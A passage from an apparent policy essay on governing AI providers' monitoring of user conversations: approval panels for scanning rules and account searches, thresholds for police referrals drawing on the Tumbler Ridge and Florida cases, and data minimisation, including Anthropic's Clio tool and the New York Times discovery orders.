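| Human review of a flag | Nobody, case by case; approval of the rule covers it | An approved rule produced the flag | Automatic log of rule, reader, time and outcome | No special route needed | When the reader closes the case, or after seven days |
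| Account search after a flag | Internal approver | Facts in the full conversation, beyond the risk score, make catastrophic misuse a realistic possibility | Those facts, the limits of the search, innocent explanations considered | Staff search first; approver decides within 24 hours | After seven days |
| Search started by a name | One panel member | Specific evidence about the person, and exceptional importance | The evidence, where it came from, who asked | Internal approver allows it; panel member decides within 24 hours | After seven days |
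| New kind of misuse | Full panel | Realistic risk of mass harm that refusals and blocking would not prevent | Public description, with confidential evidence | Company may scan for 14 days while the panel decides | After a year |

Testing a new rule requires some scanning before anyone has approved the rule. Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, may intercept signals to develop its technology with a court permit, but it may use what it finds as intelligence only if that use fits its approved purposes. A company could likewise run a draft rule over stored conversations, count the flags and have someone read a sample with names removed, without acting against the users.

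The six-month limit comes from the old British national security warrants, which lapsed after that time. To renew one, the agency had to assess what the interception had produced. A company seeking renewal would report how many conversations each rule had flagged and how many had turned out to be dangerous. A rule aimed at a very rare attack might find nothing for years and still be worth keeping, so the company should also be able to show that the rule catches planted test conversations.

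Microsoft already has a stricter written rule for human review. Its employees can open flagged prompts from business customers only on secured workstations, after a team manager approves the request. This stops casual browsing, but with 1,000 flags a day, a manager would probably approve requests at least as fast as Utah's judges approve warrants. It would be better to have software assign the cases, so that readers can't choose whose conversations they open.

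An account search exposes much more, so it deserves a deliberate decision. OpenAI already treats it as something like a separate stage. According to Cheon and colleagues, it sends conversations with signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria", but they could not find the criteria in its public documents. If reviewers failed to settle one flag in a hundred, the invented company would have about 70 search requests a week, which one or two full-time approvers could read properly. The seven-day limit has a precedent in Britain, where analysts could access intercepted material for a fixed period and had to update their reasons to extend it.

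The scheme is strictest about searches that begin with a name. A flagged user has written something that an approved rule picked up, but a name can come from any source. Such searches can still be justified, for example when another AI company warns that it has just banned someone for trying to culture a pathogen, since that person may well have a second account elsewhere. Requests from the police should go through legal process, because a company that searches on their behalf may become a government agent. Users who ask for help with a hacked account have agreed to the search, so staff would need no further permission.

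### The student's question under the scheme

In the student's case, the panel approved the biology category months before her conversation. It would have asked how often the rules flagged people in her position, and it might have asked for changes to a rule that mostly flagged microbiologists.

Suppose software flags a user's question the night before a seminar and assigns it to a reviewer. The reviewer sees the whole conversation without her name, finds the mention of the seminar and closes the case. The reviewer's access then ends, and only the log entry remains. Nobody outside the review team has to act, which is about right for a mistake that takes two minutes to correct.

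If she never mentioned the seminar, the reviewer might ask to search her account. The internal approver would want to know what the search was for and could limit it to biology conversations from the past month. The reviewer would then see from her thesis drafts that she had done nothing wrong, without opening her medical question or the angry email to her supervisor. The approver could also refuse the search, because an ordinary question about a published paper isn't evidence of misuse, however high the score.

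Suppose she then complains online about her blocked answer, and an annoyed manager wants to see what else she has been asking. A panel member would have to approve that search, and the manager would have no evidence to justify it. Most managers would never make such a request, because they would be too embarrassed to put it in writing.

### How a search spreads to new subjects

A company with a good system for finding bioweapons researchers will soon be asked to use it for other purposes. After a school shooting, people will ask why it doesn't look for shooters, and then perhaps for drug dealers. Under the scheme, permission to look for biological weapons wouldn't let staff search someone's account for signs of fraud, though companies could keep enforcing their ordinary rules against harassment and fraud.

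A closed list of permitted purposes helps, but only if its entries are narrow. Swedish law allows the FRA's signals intelligence for eight purposes, including monitoring the spread of weapons of mass destruction and serious external threats to infrastructure, and nobody may use the results in a criminal investigation. For AI providers, an entry such as "harmful biology" would be as vague as the British certificates on terrorism and would cover most of the student's degree. "Practical help with making or spreading a pathogen capable of mass casualties" is much better.

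Small edits are harder to control than new categories. If a company revised its biology rules every month and each revision produced 10% more flags, the number of flags would triple in a year, even though no single change looked important. The internal approver should therefore compare each new version with the one the panel originally approved, rather than with last month's. The panel could also set a ceiling on flags and require the company to ask the panel again before exceeding it.

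Complaints from large customers currently seem to be the main outside check on expansion. Pressure from businesses made Anthropic retreat from its 30-day storage rule in less than three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A panel with a privacy representative would give ordinary users some of the same influence.

Annual expiry matters most after a frightening event, when refusing a new category would be politically very hard. The company then has to explain every year why it still needs the permission, whereas without an expiry date critics would have to campaign to end it.

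### Objections to outside approval

There are few detailed proposals for approving monitoring inside AI companies. De Mello Barreto's independent boards would supervise monitoring rather than authorise it. Just Security published a call for a wider system of independent boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils", on the ground that neither governments nor companies can be trusted to protect the public. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, published by Tech Policy Press, members of the independent board that Meta launched in 2019 to oversee its platforms offer AI companies lessons from their experience.

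Cheon and colleagues accept scanning and human review without an outside approver if the company discloses the scope and standards of both. They require a human decision only before a referral. Disclosure is cheaper than running a panel, and it lets users choose another service. But publishing enough detail for users to judge whether a particular rule is reasonable would also help attackers, whereas a panel could examine that detail in confidence.

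The most obvious objection is delay, since an attacker who is close to success won't wait for a panel to meet. However, the scheme requires no approval for blocking an answer or suspending an account, so the company can stop helping the attacker within seconds. Finding out what the attacker has already learned remains urgent, and the scheme lets staff do this without waiting for approval.

Sweden has let its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, grant itself an interception permit when waiting for the court would cause a delay or other inconvenience of essential importance to the mission. The FRA must notify the court immediately, and the court then quickly reviews the permit and can change or revoke it. However, revoking a permit can't undo any reading that has already happened. The privacy representative may also be absent in urgent cases, leaving nobody to argue against the permit when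 mistakes are most likely.

A company could limit the damage by ending an emergency search automatically if no decision arrives within 24 hours, and by publishing how often it uses the emergency route. After a refusal, it would delete what it had found and take no action against the user. An exception seems unavoidable for evidence of an imminent attack, which the company should act on even if the search that found it was improper. The employee who ordered the search should still have to answer for it.

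Companies may also fear **leaks**, since an attacker who knew the detection rules could evade them. The panel would rarely need exact thresholds, and it could read the rules on the company's premises. Showing it only categories would be safer, but would leave it as poorly placed to judge proportionality as the Swedish court with its thousands of terms. The added risk from a few vetted outsiders seems small compared with the access that companies already give. OpenAI reportedly has hundreds of contractors reading users' ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Those contractors may know nothing about detection rules, but the conversations are at least as sensitive as the rules.

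Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. A firm with 15 employees can't keep an internal approver who is independent of the review team, because the review team may be one person. Several small firms could share a panel and an approver and pay per request. Exempting small firms would be simpler, and it would do little for attackers because the firms could still scan, but their users would lose protection just because they chose a small company.

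The hardest problem is that internal approvers depend on their employer. A manager who approves access for their own team, as at Microsoft, may also be responsible for clearing its backlog. Anthropic's product counsel, Mengyi Xu, described the tension between safety and privacy as one of the hardest questions the company faces every day (Whitford, 2026, *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety*). People who settle such questions daily will find it difficult to keep refusing close colleagues, particularly after a near miss.

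The European judges valued internal scrutiny but still required an independent body to approve an operation as a whole. The scheme therefore leaves decisions about categories, searches by name and new kinds of misuse to the panel. For account searches, the approver would find it easier to refuse requests if they had a fixed term, protection from dismissal and a rule that only the panel could overturn a refusal. The panel could also test the approver by secretly adding flawed requests to the queue. If the approver let most of them through, the panel would have to take over account searches itself, despite the delay.

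## When should a provider report a user to the authorities?

A company can't take back a report once the police have it, though it can delete the results of an account search it shouldn't have made. Failing to report can also have irreversible consequences.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Staff reviewed whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

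In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy said the company had not made a referral because its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it then required (O'Leary, 2026). She also disclosed that the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users had missed. The company found that account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

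The June 2025 decision was wrong because OpenAI's threshold for reporting was too high, not because its software missed the account. The software had flagged that one account among hundreds of millions of users, and people with the power to refer it had read it while considering a referral. A better classifier would not have changed their decision. OpenAI did fail to detect the second account, but by then it had already decided that what it knew didn't justify contacting the authorities.

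OpenAI has since changed its threshold from signs of planning to signs of risk. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By the time of O'Leary's letter, a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer a case, and mental health and behavioural experts helped to assess difficult cases. In April 2026 OpenAI published the same flexible criteria and wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk". O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

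She dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when the changes took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI already had a rule that covered the account but had not gone back and applied it. A company that lowers its threshold could recheck the accounts it banned for violence over the past year. It would have to read some conversations a second time, but only those of users whose conduct it had already judged serious enough for a ban.

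Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved the victims. David Eby, premier of British Columbia, said the company could have prevented the attack. But the police would still have needed grounds to act, and more than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor the authorities had released the exact conversations. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack. If much of that planning was in the first account, the reviewers' decision looks much worse, though planning is far easier to recognise after the event.

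OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web (2026).

### Referrals that led to police action

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them and contacted law enforcement, according to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later told investigators she used AI like a "diary".

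She is charged with a felony under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of mass shootings or terrorism and could be sentenced to up to 15 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where defendants normally enter a plea, for 2 November. The charge is unproven, and Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October.

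Cheon and colleagues note that some threat laws assume the threat reached another person, or that another person could have seen it. If the user in this case wrote only to Claude, the first people to read the threat may have been Anthropic's reviewers. If a court counted them as the audience, part of the offence would exist only because the company monitored the conversation.

A former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida pleaded guilty after OpenAI's reviewers reported him to the FBI. His girlfriend had left him in March 2026, and he told ChatGPT, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026). He described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and shooting her, then himself, if she refused to take him back. The FBI passed the conversations to the county sheriff about six days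 before his arrest. Detectives compared them with texts he had sent the woman and concluded that the threat was credible.

ifeng's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026) gives the date of the arrest as 29 May and lists three charges, including stalking and written threats, with a combined maximum of 25 years. He admitted all three. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor, and barred him from contacting the woman or having guns, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). He had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. His lawyer said he owned no guns, as 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports.

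It is unclear how quickly the referral worked. Huxiu dates the threats to May, but Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates the conversation to March. If March is right, his deadline had passed almost two months before the sheriff heard of the threat. In that case, either OpenAI or the FBI handled an urgent threat far too slowly.

This referral is easier to defend than the one in the Claude case. The analyst was already harassing a real person who had tried to block him, so the police could check his words against his conduct. The publicly reported evidence against the woman in the Claude case is what she wrote in her chats. Contacting the police was reasonable because her threat named a target and a weapon, but it's harder to tell whether she meant it.

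*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* lists an armed police call-out in Strasbourg among three episodes that show what is at stake when companies refer users to the authorities. Christakis's summary mentions no charge or conviction, so the episode is better evidence of how forcefully police can respond to a referral than of whether this referral was right. Officers who expect an armed attacker may hurt someone, even if the user was only writing fiction.

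Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware report that counts at least three such conversations reaching the police since August. These cases can't show how accurate referrals are in general, because the public usually hears of a referral when it has led to an arrest. If officers visit someone and find nothing, there is no court record for a journalist to find.

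### What the companies tell their users

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and compared them with eight criteria for a justified referral. They based the criteria mainly on rules for people and firms that hold private information, namely American health privacy law, the emergency exception for stored messages, and California's rules for psychotherapists.

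Each criterion is "required", "presumptive" or "recommended". A referral is justified only if every required criterion is met. A company may set aside a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. Recommended criteria give users extra protection. The table shows the results if each company's most specific statement about referrals takes precedence over its general privacy policy.

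| Criterion | Strength | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
| Harm is about to happen | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
| An identifiable person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive | No company required it |
| A person decides, from facts in the conversation, and the company publishes which facts matter | Required | Only OpenAI said that people decide; no company published the facts |
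| The recipient suits the risk, so self-harm cases do not go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI excluded self-harm |
| The company names the kinds of information it sends, and sends only what is necessary | Required | Only Microsoft mentioned a limit on the amount |
| The state separately controls punishment for the conversation itself | Recommended | Outside the companies' control |
| Users know the criteria and procedure in advance | Required | Only OpenAI described the steps from detection to referral |
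| Users learn of the referral once the danger has passed | Recommended | No company promised it |

(The last two rows are halves of one criterion.)

OpenAI's good result depends heavily on which of its documents governs. In its April 2026 safety notice, OpenAI limited referrals to imminent and credible risks to others. In its September 2026 privacy policy, it kept the right to share personal data with governments to protect its own rights and property, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms. If the privacy policy governs, no company has limited referrals to threats to life or to imminent danger. OpenAI doesn't state which document prevails, though it could do so by adding a sentence to its privacy policy. A lawyer could argue that the safety notice prevails because it is more specific, or that the privacy policy prevails because it is more recent.

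Three evaluators judged each company separately on eight items, making 48 judgements in all. They at first read the broad provisions as the real scope of referral, but then adopted the rule that the specific statement prevails and redid the seven judgements it affected. Three of those were about OpenAI, and all three became more favourable.

The three evaluators also wrote the study. They agreed unanimously on 41 of the 48 final judgements, or 85%, but people who have worked out guidelines together tend to apply them alike. The study reports this openly, and its most important findings hold either way. None of the six companies disclosed the facts that decide a referral or promised to tell users afterwards. The failure to promise notification is hard to excuse, because five of the six have a policy of notifying users when a government asks for their data.

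OpenAI has published more specific commitments for its Trusted Contact feature than for referrals to the police. The feature alerts someone the user has chosen if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI promises human review of every alert, aims to finish that review in under an hour, and sends no chat details. It has published no comparable time limit or restriction on content for police referrals, which have much more serious consequences.

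A provider that discloses little about how it refers users to the police may still handle referrals well. Anthropic doesn't promise in its public documents that a person will decide on a referral, but according to the arrest report in Florida, a human review team did. The documents also allow Anthropic to report a user when the only risk is serious harm to property. A user who read them carefully would know that Anthropic might call the police, but would have little idea what would make it do so.

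Cheon and colleagues would also separate preventing harm from punishment by requiring a judge's approval before a referred conversation could be used to punish the user for the conversation itself. This requirement might have made little difference to the analyst, since the police also had his texts, but it could matter a great deal in the Claude case.

### Proposals for a referral rule

The NYU Center on Tech Policy's plan, summarized in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, would require AI companies to write, publish and follow a policy for escalating signs of violence. Companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats to the authorities after human review, and could use their discretion with worrying material that isn't clearly illegal. Some people in crisis might go to 988, the American crisis line, instead of 911, the emergency number. Accountability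 would depend on whether a company had followed its policy in good faith.

This would help by making companies put their rules in writing, where others could check them. But it might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge. If the June 2025 conversations named no target or date, the decision to report would still have been left to OpenAI, which chose not to contact the authorities.

Lior proposes a legal duty to protect or warn, which courts would apply narrowly and case by case. The proposal follows *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling in a family's lawsuit against a university for failing to warn of the danger from a patient. The court held that a therapist with good reason to believe that a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The logic is that special knowledge of a serious threat, together with the ability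 to act on it, can create a duty to act (Fortune, 2026).

American courts could adopt such a duty without new legislation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* finds a similar proposal for AI therapy apps legally plausible, because judges created the original duty. As the article's title suggests, it may be difficult to limit the duty to therapy apps, since a car or a home speaker may also pick up signs of danger.

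A therapist has usually met the patient and can ask questions before deciding, whereas a company's reviewer reads text from a stranger and may have a thousand more conversations waiting. A duty based on an identifiable victim would fit the analyst's former girlfriend well, but it would do less for a town that a future attacker had never named. Courts would also work out the limits of the duty in lawsuits after people had died, and until then nervous companies would probably report too much, as banks do.

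Eby wants a national minimum threshold for every company because he thinks they "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". He also objected that companies face no apparent consequences for failing to follow their own thresholds. A common threshold would stop companies from competing for customers by promising never to call the police, but it would also increase reporting at every company. The Canadian government left compulsory reporting out of Bill C-34.

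Cheon and colleagues would allow a referral without a known target or date if the conversation reveals concrete means and preparations, and a human reviewer has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. Someone who writes that they have bought a gun for an attack would qualify, even if they hadn't chosen a place. The rule would exclude novelists and people who write "I want to kill them" in a rage but show no sign of preparation. This seems the best of the proposed rules, though nobody can say whether it would have led to a report about the Tumbler Ridge shooter without seeing the conversations.

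### When there is no named victim or date

A plan for a biological attack may have no particular victim, and the attacker may not know for months whether the plan is feasible. A rule that requires an identifiable target and an imminent attack could therefore miss the most serious cases. Because the possible harm is so large, it's tempting to report a user even when evidence is lacking.

Some arithmetic shows where that leads. Let p be the chance that a flagged user is dangerous, q the chance that reporting a dangerous user prevents an attack, H the harm of an attack and C the harm of reporting an innocent person. A company that simply weighed the two harms would refer the user when:

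p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack is ten million times as bad as one mistaken police visit, and one in 10,000 referrals of dangerous users would prevent an attack. The company should then refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. On the hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day, about 0.8% of the flags that pass both filters are correct. Because this is above the 0.1% threshold, the company would send all 1,000 daily flags to the police without reading any.

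The chance that a referral prevents an attack, q, shouldn't be treated as fixed, because it falls when police receive too many referrals. Police who receive 1,000 reports a day can't investigate them properly and may leave the one that matters unread. If that volume made each referral a hundred times less likely to prevent an attack, the threshold for referral would rise to about 9%. Human review also raises p for most of the users who remain, and it is much less burdensome than a police visit. So even someone who cares only about preventing attacks has good reason to want few referrals, each with strong evidence.

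The exception proposed by Cheon and colleagues adapts well to catastrophic misuse, where evidence of preparation can replace the need for a specific victim and date. A reviewer would look for signs that the user had obtained restricted material or equipment, had tried to hide a purchase from a supplier, or had access to a laboratory and had said they wanted to hurt people. Jailbreak attempts alone would be weak evidence, because curious people and security researchers make them constantly. The microbiology student has asked about a published paper and has shown no intent to harm and no preparation, so no risk score should be enough to refer her to the authorities.

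A referral also has to add something to the steps the company has already taken. A ban does very little to stop someone who has a gun, as the Tumbler Ridge shooting showed. It does more to hinder someone who needs a model's help to make a pathogen. If that person has only asked questions, banning them and watching for new accounts may be enough. If they already have the material, the danger continues without the chatbot, and the company should report them.

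Cheon and colleagues rule out referral for a risk to property alone, which raises a further problem for cyber attacks. An attack that would shut down hospitals clearly passes their test, because patients could die, but one that would destroy $1 billion in financial records would not. Strict limits make sense for ordinary theft and vandalism, but a separate and equally narrow exception seems justified for property damage on the scale of $1 billion. In the United States, the emergency-disclosure rule wouldn't cover such cases.

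When a threat has no date, there is time for someone else to check the decision to report it. If a user threatens to attack tonight, staff should call the police immediately, and the outside panel that approves new kinds of scanning should review that decision afterwards. If an attack appears to be months away, the company can ask a panel member first and still act within a day or two. The panel member should see the whole conversation and the best innocent explanation for it, because nobody can undo the referral if an excerpt turns out to be misleading.

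### Police, a specialist agency or another AI company

Local police are the right people to alert when an attack may happen within hours, since they can reach the user or the victim quickly. They are a poor choice for judging whether someone could really grow a pathogen. An officer who can't tell a dangerous plan from thesis research may drop a serious case or search an innocent student's home.

A national agency with scientific staff could ask better questions. It could also connect reports that look weak separately, such as one company's report that a user asked about equipment and another's that the same user asked about spreading a disease. For cyber attacks, the natural recipient is often the national cyber security agency or the organisation under threat, which can fix the vulnerability without anyone arresting the user. But a central agency would have a central list of suspects that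 included innocent people, and De Mello Barreto's proposed clearing house would have the same weakness.

Passing a report between offices takes time, as the analyst's case may show. OpenAI's new direct contact with the Canadian police should help reduce that delay. The best arrangement is probably a specialist contact who is on duty at all hours and can alert local police. It would also leave companies free to call the emergency services themselves if lives are in immediate danger.

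Whether to report a user also depends on the user's country. Cheon and colleagues found no company that stated whether its referral criteria differ between countries. In some countries the police treat protest as terrorism, so a company that referred every "credible threat" to the local authorities could turn in a dissident. A company should decide in advance which authorities it will report to and for which crimes, because an employee handling an urgent case at night is unlikely to make these decisions well.

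Another AI company is sometimes the most useful recipient of a report, because a banned attacker can open an account with a competitor the same day. OpenAI and Meta reserve the right in their privacy policies to share user information with "industry peers". Neither policy specifies what evidence is enough for a warning or what the other company may do with the information.

A company that finds a new jailbreak can warn its competitors about the technique without naming anyone, and it has little reason not to. A warning about a particular user needs an identifier, such as an email address or a payment card number. The companies could compare scrambled identifiers, so that a competitor learned a name only if the person was already its customer. Scrambling gives limited protection for email addresses, however, because anyone with a long list of addresses can scramble each one and look for a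 match. The company should normally not share the conversation itself. The American emergency exception covers only disclosures to government bodies, so a company that sent the text to a competitor would probably have to rely on the consent in its terms of service.

Identifiers may also fail to reveal that a dangerous user has opened a new account. OpenAI did not recognise the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account on its own service until it had her name. Companies that receive a warning will not recognise a determined attacker who uses a new email address and a prepaid card. Sharing warnings should work better for vetted access to the most capable models, because applicants must prove their identity.

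If companies share warnings about users, one mistake could get an innocent user banned from every major chatbot, with no company clearly responsible. A company should therefore send a warning that names a user only on evidence that would justify, or nearly justify, a referral to the authorities. The recipient should treat the warning as a reason to ask permission to search the user's account, not as a reason for a ban. Every warning should expire unless the sender renews it, and a sender that clears the user should have to tell every company it warned.

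## What should be deleted, masked or kept beyond the provider's reach?

Conversations that a company stores for safety purposes can later leak, be misread by reviewers or end up with another party's lawyers. But a company that deletes everything quickly can't recognise an attack prepared over several months. Minimisation rules have to balance these risks at each step of monitoring. A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much can depend on what a company has kept.

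### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles, and other publishers joined later, according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how the chatbot had used their work, but nearly all the users in those conversations had nothing to do with the dispute.

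On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). For many users, deleting a chat during this period removed it only from their own view. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new chats ended that September, but it still had to hold what it had already saved.

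In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI had offered to search the logs and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang rejected that option, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

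Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) lists the three safeguards Stein relied on: the sample was small, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the chats. He also thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phones had been tapped, because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample was at most about one in a thousand of them.

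On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, bringing the total to 108 million. The additional logs dated from before OpenAI had a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered". If OpenAI had lost track of them, no deletion schedule would have covered them, which is close to what went wrong at MI5.

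In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it could search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November the case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

OpenAI has also faced the opposite complaint from Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who told Bloomberg Law for *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data in the first place. That is a little unfair, since most users want their chat history. The argument works much better against the extra copies a company makes for its own purposes.

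American companies generally have to keep relevant records once they can anticipate a lawsuit, so a deletion schedule protects users only if it is already running by then. Removing names protects users less than it seems to, because the remaining text can still identify them. The microbiology student's thesis draft, for example, would identify her by its title page or by its subject alone.

### What each step should expose

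Scanning should leave no record when it finds nothing. A classifier can examine a message while the model is answering it and then discard the result. Users keep their own chat histories, but the safety team doesn't get a separate copy that remains after a user deletes theirs. This policy makes past misuse harder to investigate. When Anthropic discovered that its biology filters had been off for its contractors, it could check for misuse only because it still had the transcripts. A company that learns of a new jailbreak will also want to search last month's traffic. It could still run an approved rule over the histories that users had kept, but a careful attacker would have deleted his.

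Human reviewers should first see only the flagged passage, with the user's name, email address and payment details hidden. They should be able to open the rest of the conversation, because the passage alone may leave out context, such as that the question was for a seminar. The system should log when they do. Hiding the name stops reviewers from recognising a neighbour and makes them less likely to judge a chemistry question by the nationality they infer from a surname.

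But a user's identity sometimes explains why a flagged conversation is innocent, as it did for most of the transcripts flagged in Anthropic's contractor search. The reviewer's screen could show a verified role, such as "university account" or "company tester", instead of a name. This would give the reviewer most of the information the name would.

An account search needs its own approval, and the approver should limit it by subject and date. A limited search may miss evidence, for example if an attacker discussed his plan in a chat about holiday travel. If the permitted part of the account gives a reason to look further, the reviewer can ask the approver to widen the search.

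Companies should not use safety data for advertising or for training their general models. This restriction would not hinder investigators, and companies have a growing incentive to use the data in these ways. According to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and draws on past chats to personalise them if the user has memory switched on. Christakis recommends separate user controls for safety, analytics and training. Even after a user opts out of training, Anthropic may still process some content, as Wheeler (2025) notes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

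It is harder to rule out using flagged conversations to train the detection software, because examples like the student's mistaken flag could teach a classifier to stop wrongly flagging microbiologists. A company could write an artificial conversation with the same structure as the student's but none of her words, train on that, and delete the original on time. Anthropic already trains its constitutional classifiers on artificial examples, so the method is practical, though it may lose some of the oddities of real writing.

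A referral should contain only what the police need to find the person and understand the danger, along with the best evidence that the threat isn't serious. Because the police might then miss an accomplice whom the user named in another chat, the company should lock a copy of the account when it makes the referral, so that officers can get the rest with a warrant. This avoids the early deletions that hampered child-protection investigators.

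### How Clio studies conversations in groups

Some questions about misuse don't require anyone to read a particular person's chat. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described it in *Clio*. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts features, such as the language, the number of turns and a short summary of the request. Its instructions tell it to omit private details. The student's question might become "explain a passage in a published microbiology paper".
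2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are close together. The method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats the process.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
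4. Another model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see what is left, arranged from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew. It assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, none of Clio's final groups revealed private information. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

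Staff also compared 200 individual summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the failures came from long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A reviewer who saw only such a summary of the student's chat might never learn about the seminar. Summaries are good enough for sorting a queue, but someone should read the conversation before acting against the user.

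Grouped analysis is good at finding coordinated misuse. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed an organised spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also found kinds of harmless conversation that the safety classifiers kept flagging, including job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The same method could show that a biology rule was mostly flagging students, and the company could fix the rule without reading any student's work.

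Clio is bad at finding one dangerous person, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for spotting "a single example of extreme misuse". On the invented service with 100 million conversations a day, 10 of them dangerous, a random sample of one million would include a dangerous one only about one day in ten. Running Clio on all the conversations would cost about $49,000 a day at 2024 prices. Even then, if the minimum group size were 50, the 10 dangerous conversations would either be dropped at the third step or be grouped with many harmless ones.

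When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. The reassuring privacy result from 2024 doesn't cover this version. Using Clio this way is closer to scanning, so it should need the same approval as any other detection rule.

### What followed Clio

Clio's privacy depends on several imperfect filters in a row. *Urania* (2025) describes a successor with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee covers any two sets of conversations, D and D′, that differ in only one conversation. For any possible result R:

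probability of R from D ≤ e^ε × probability of R from D′

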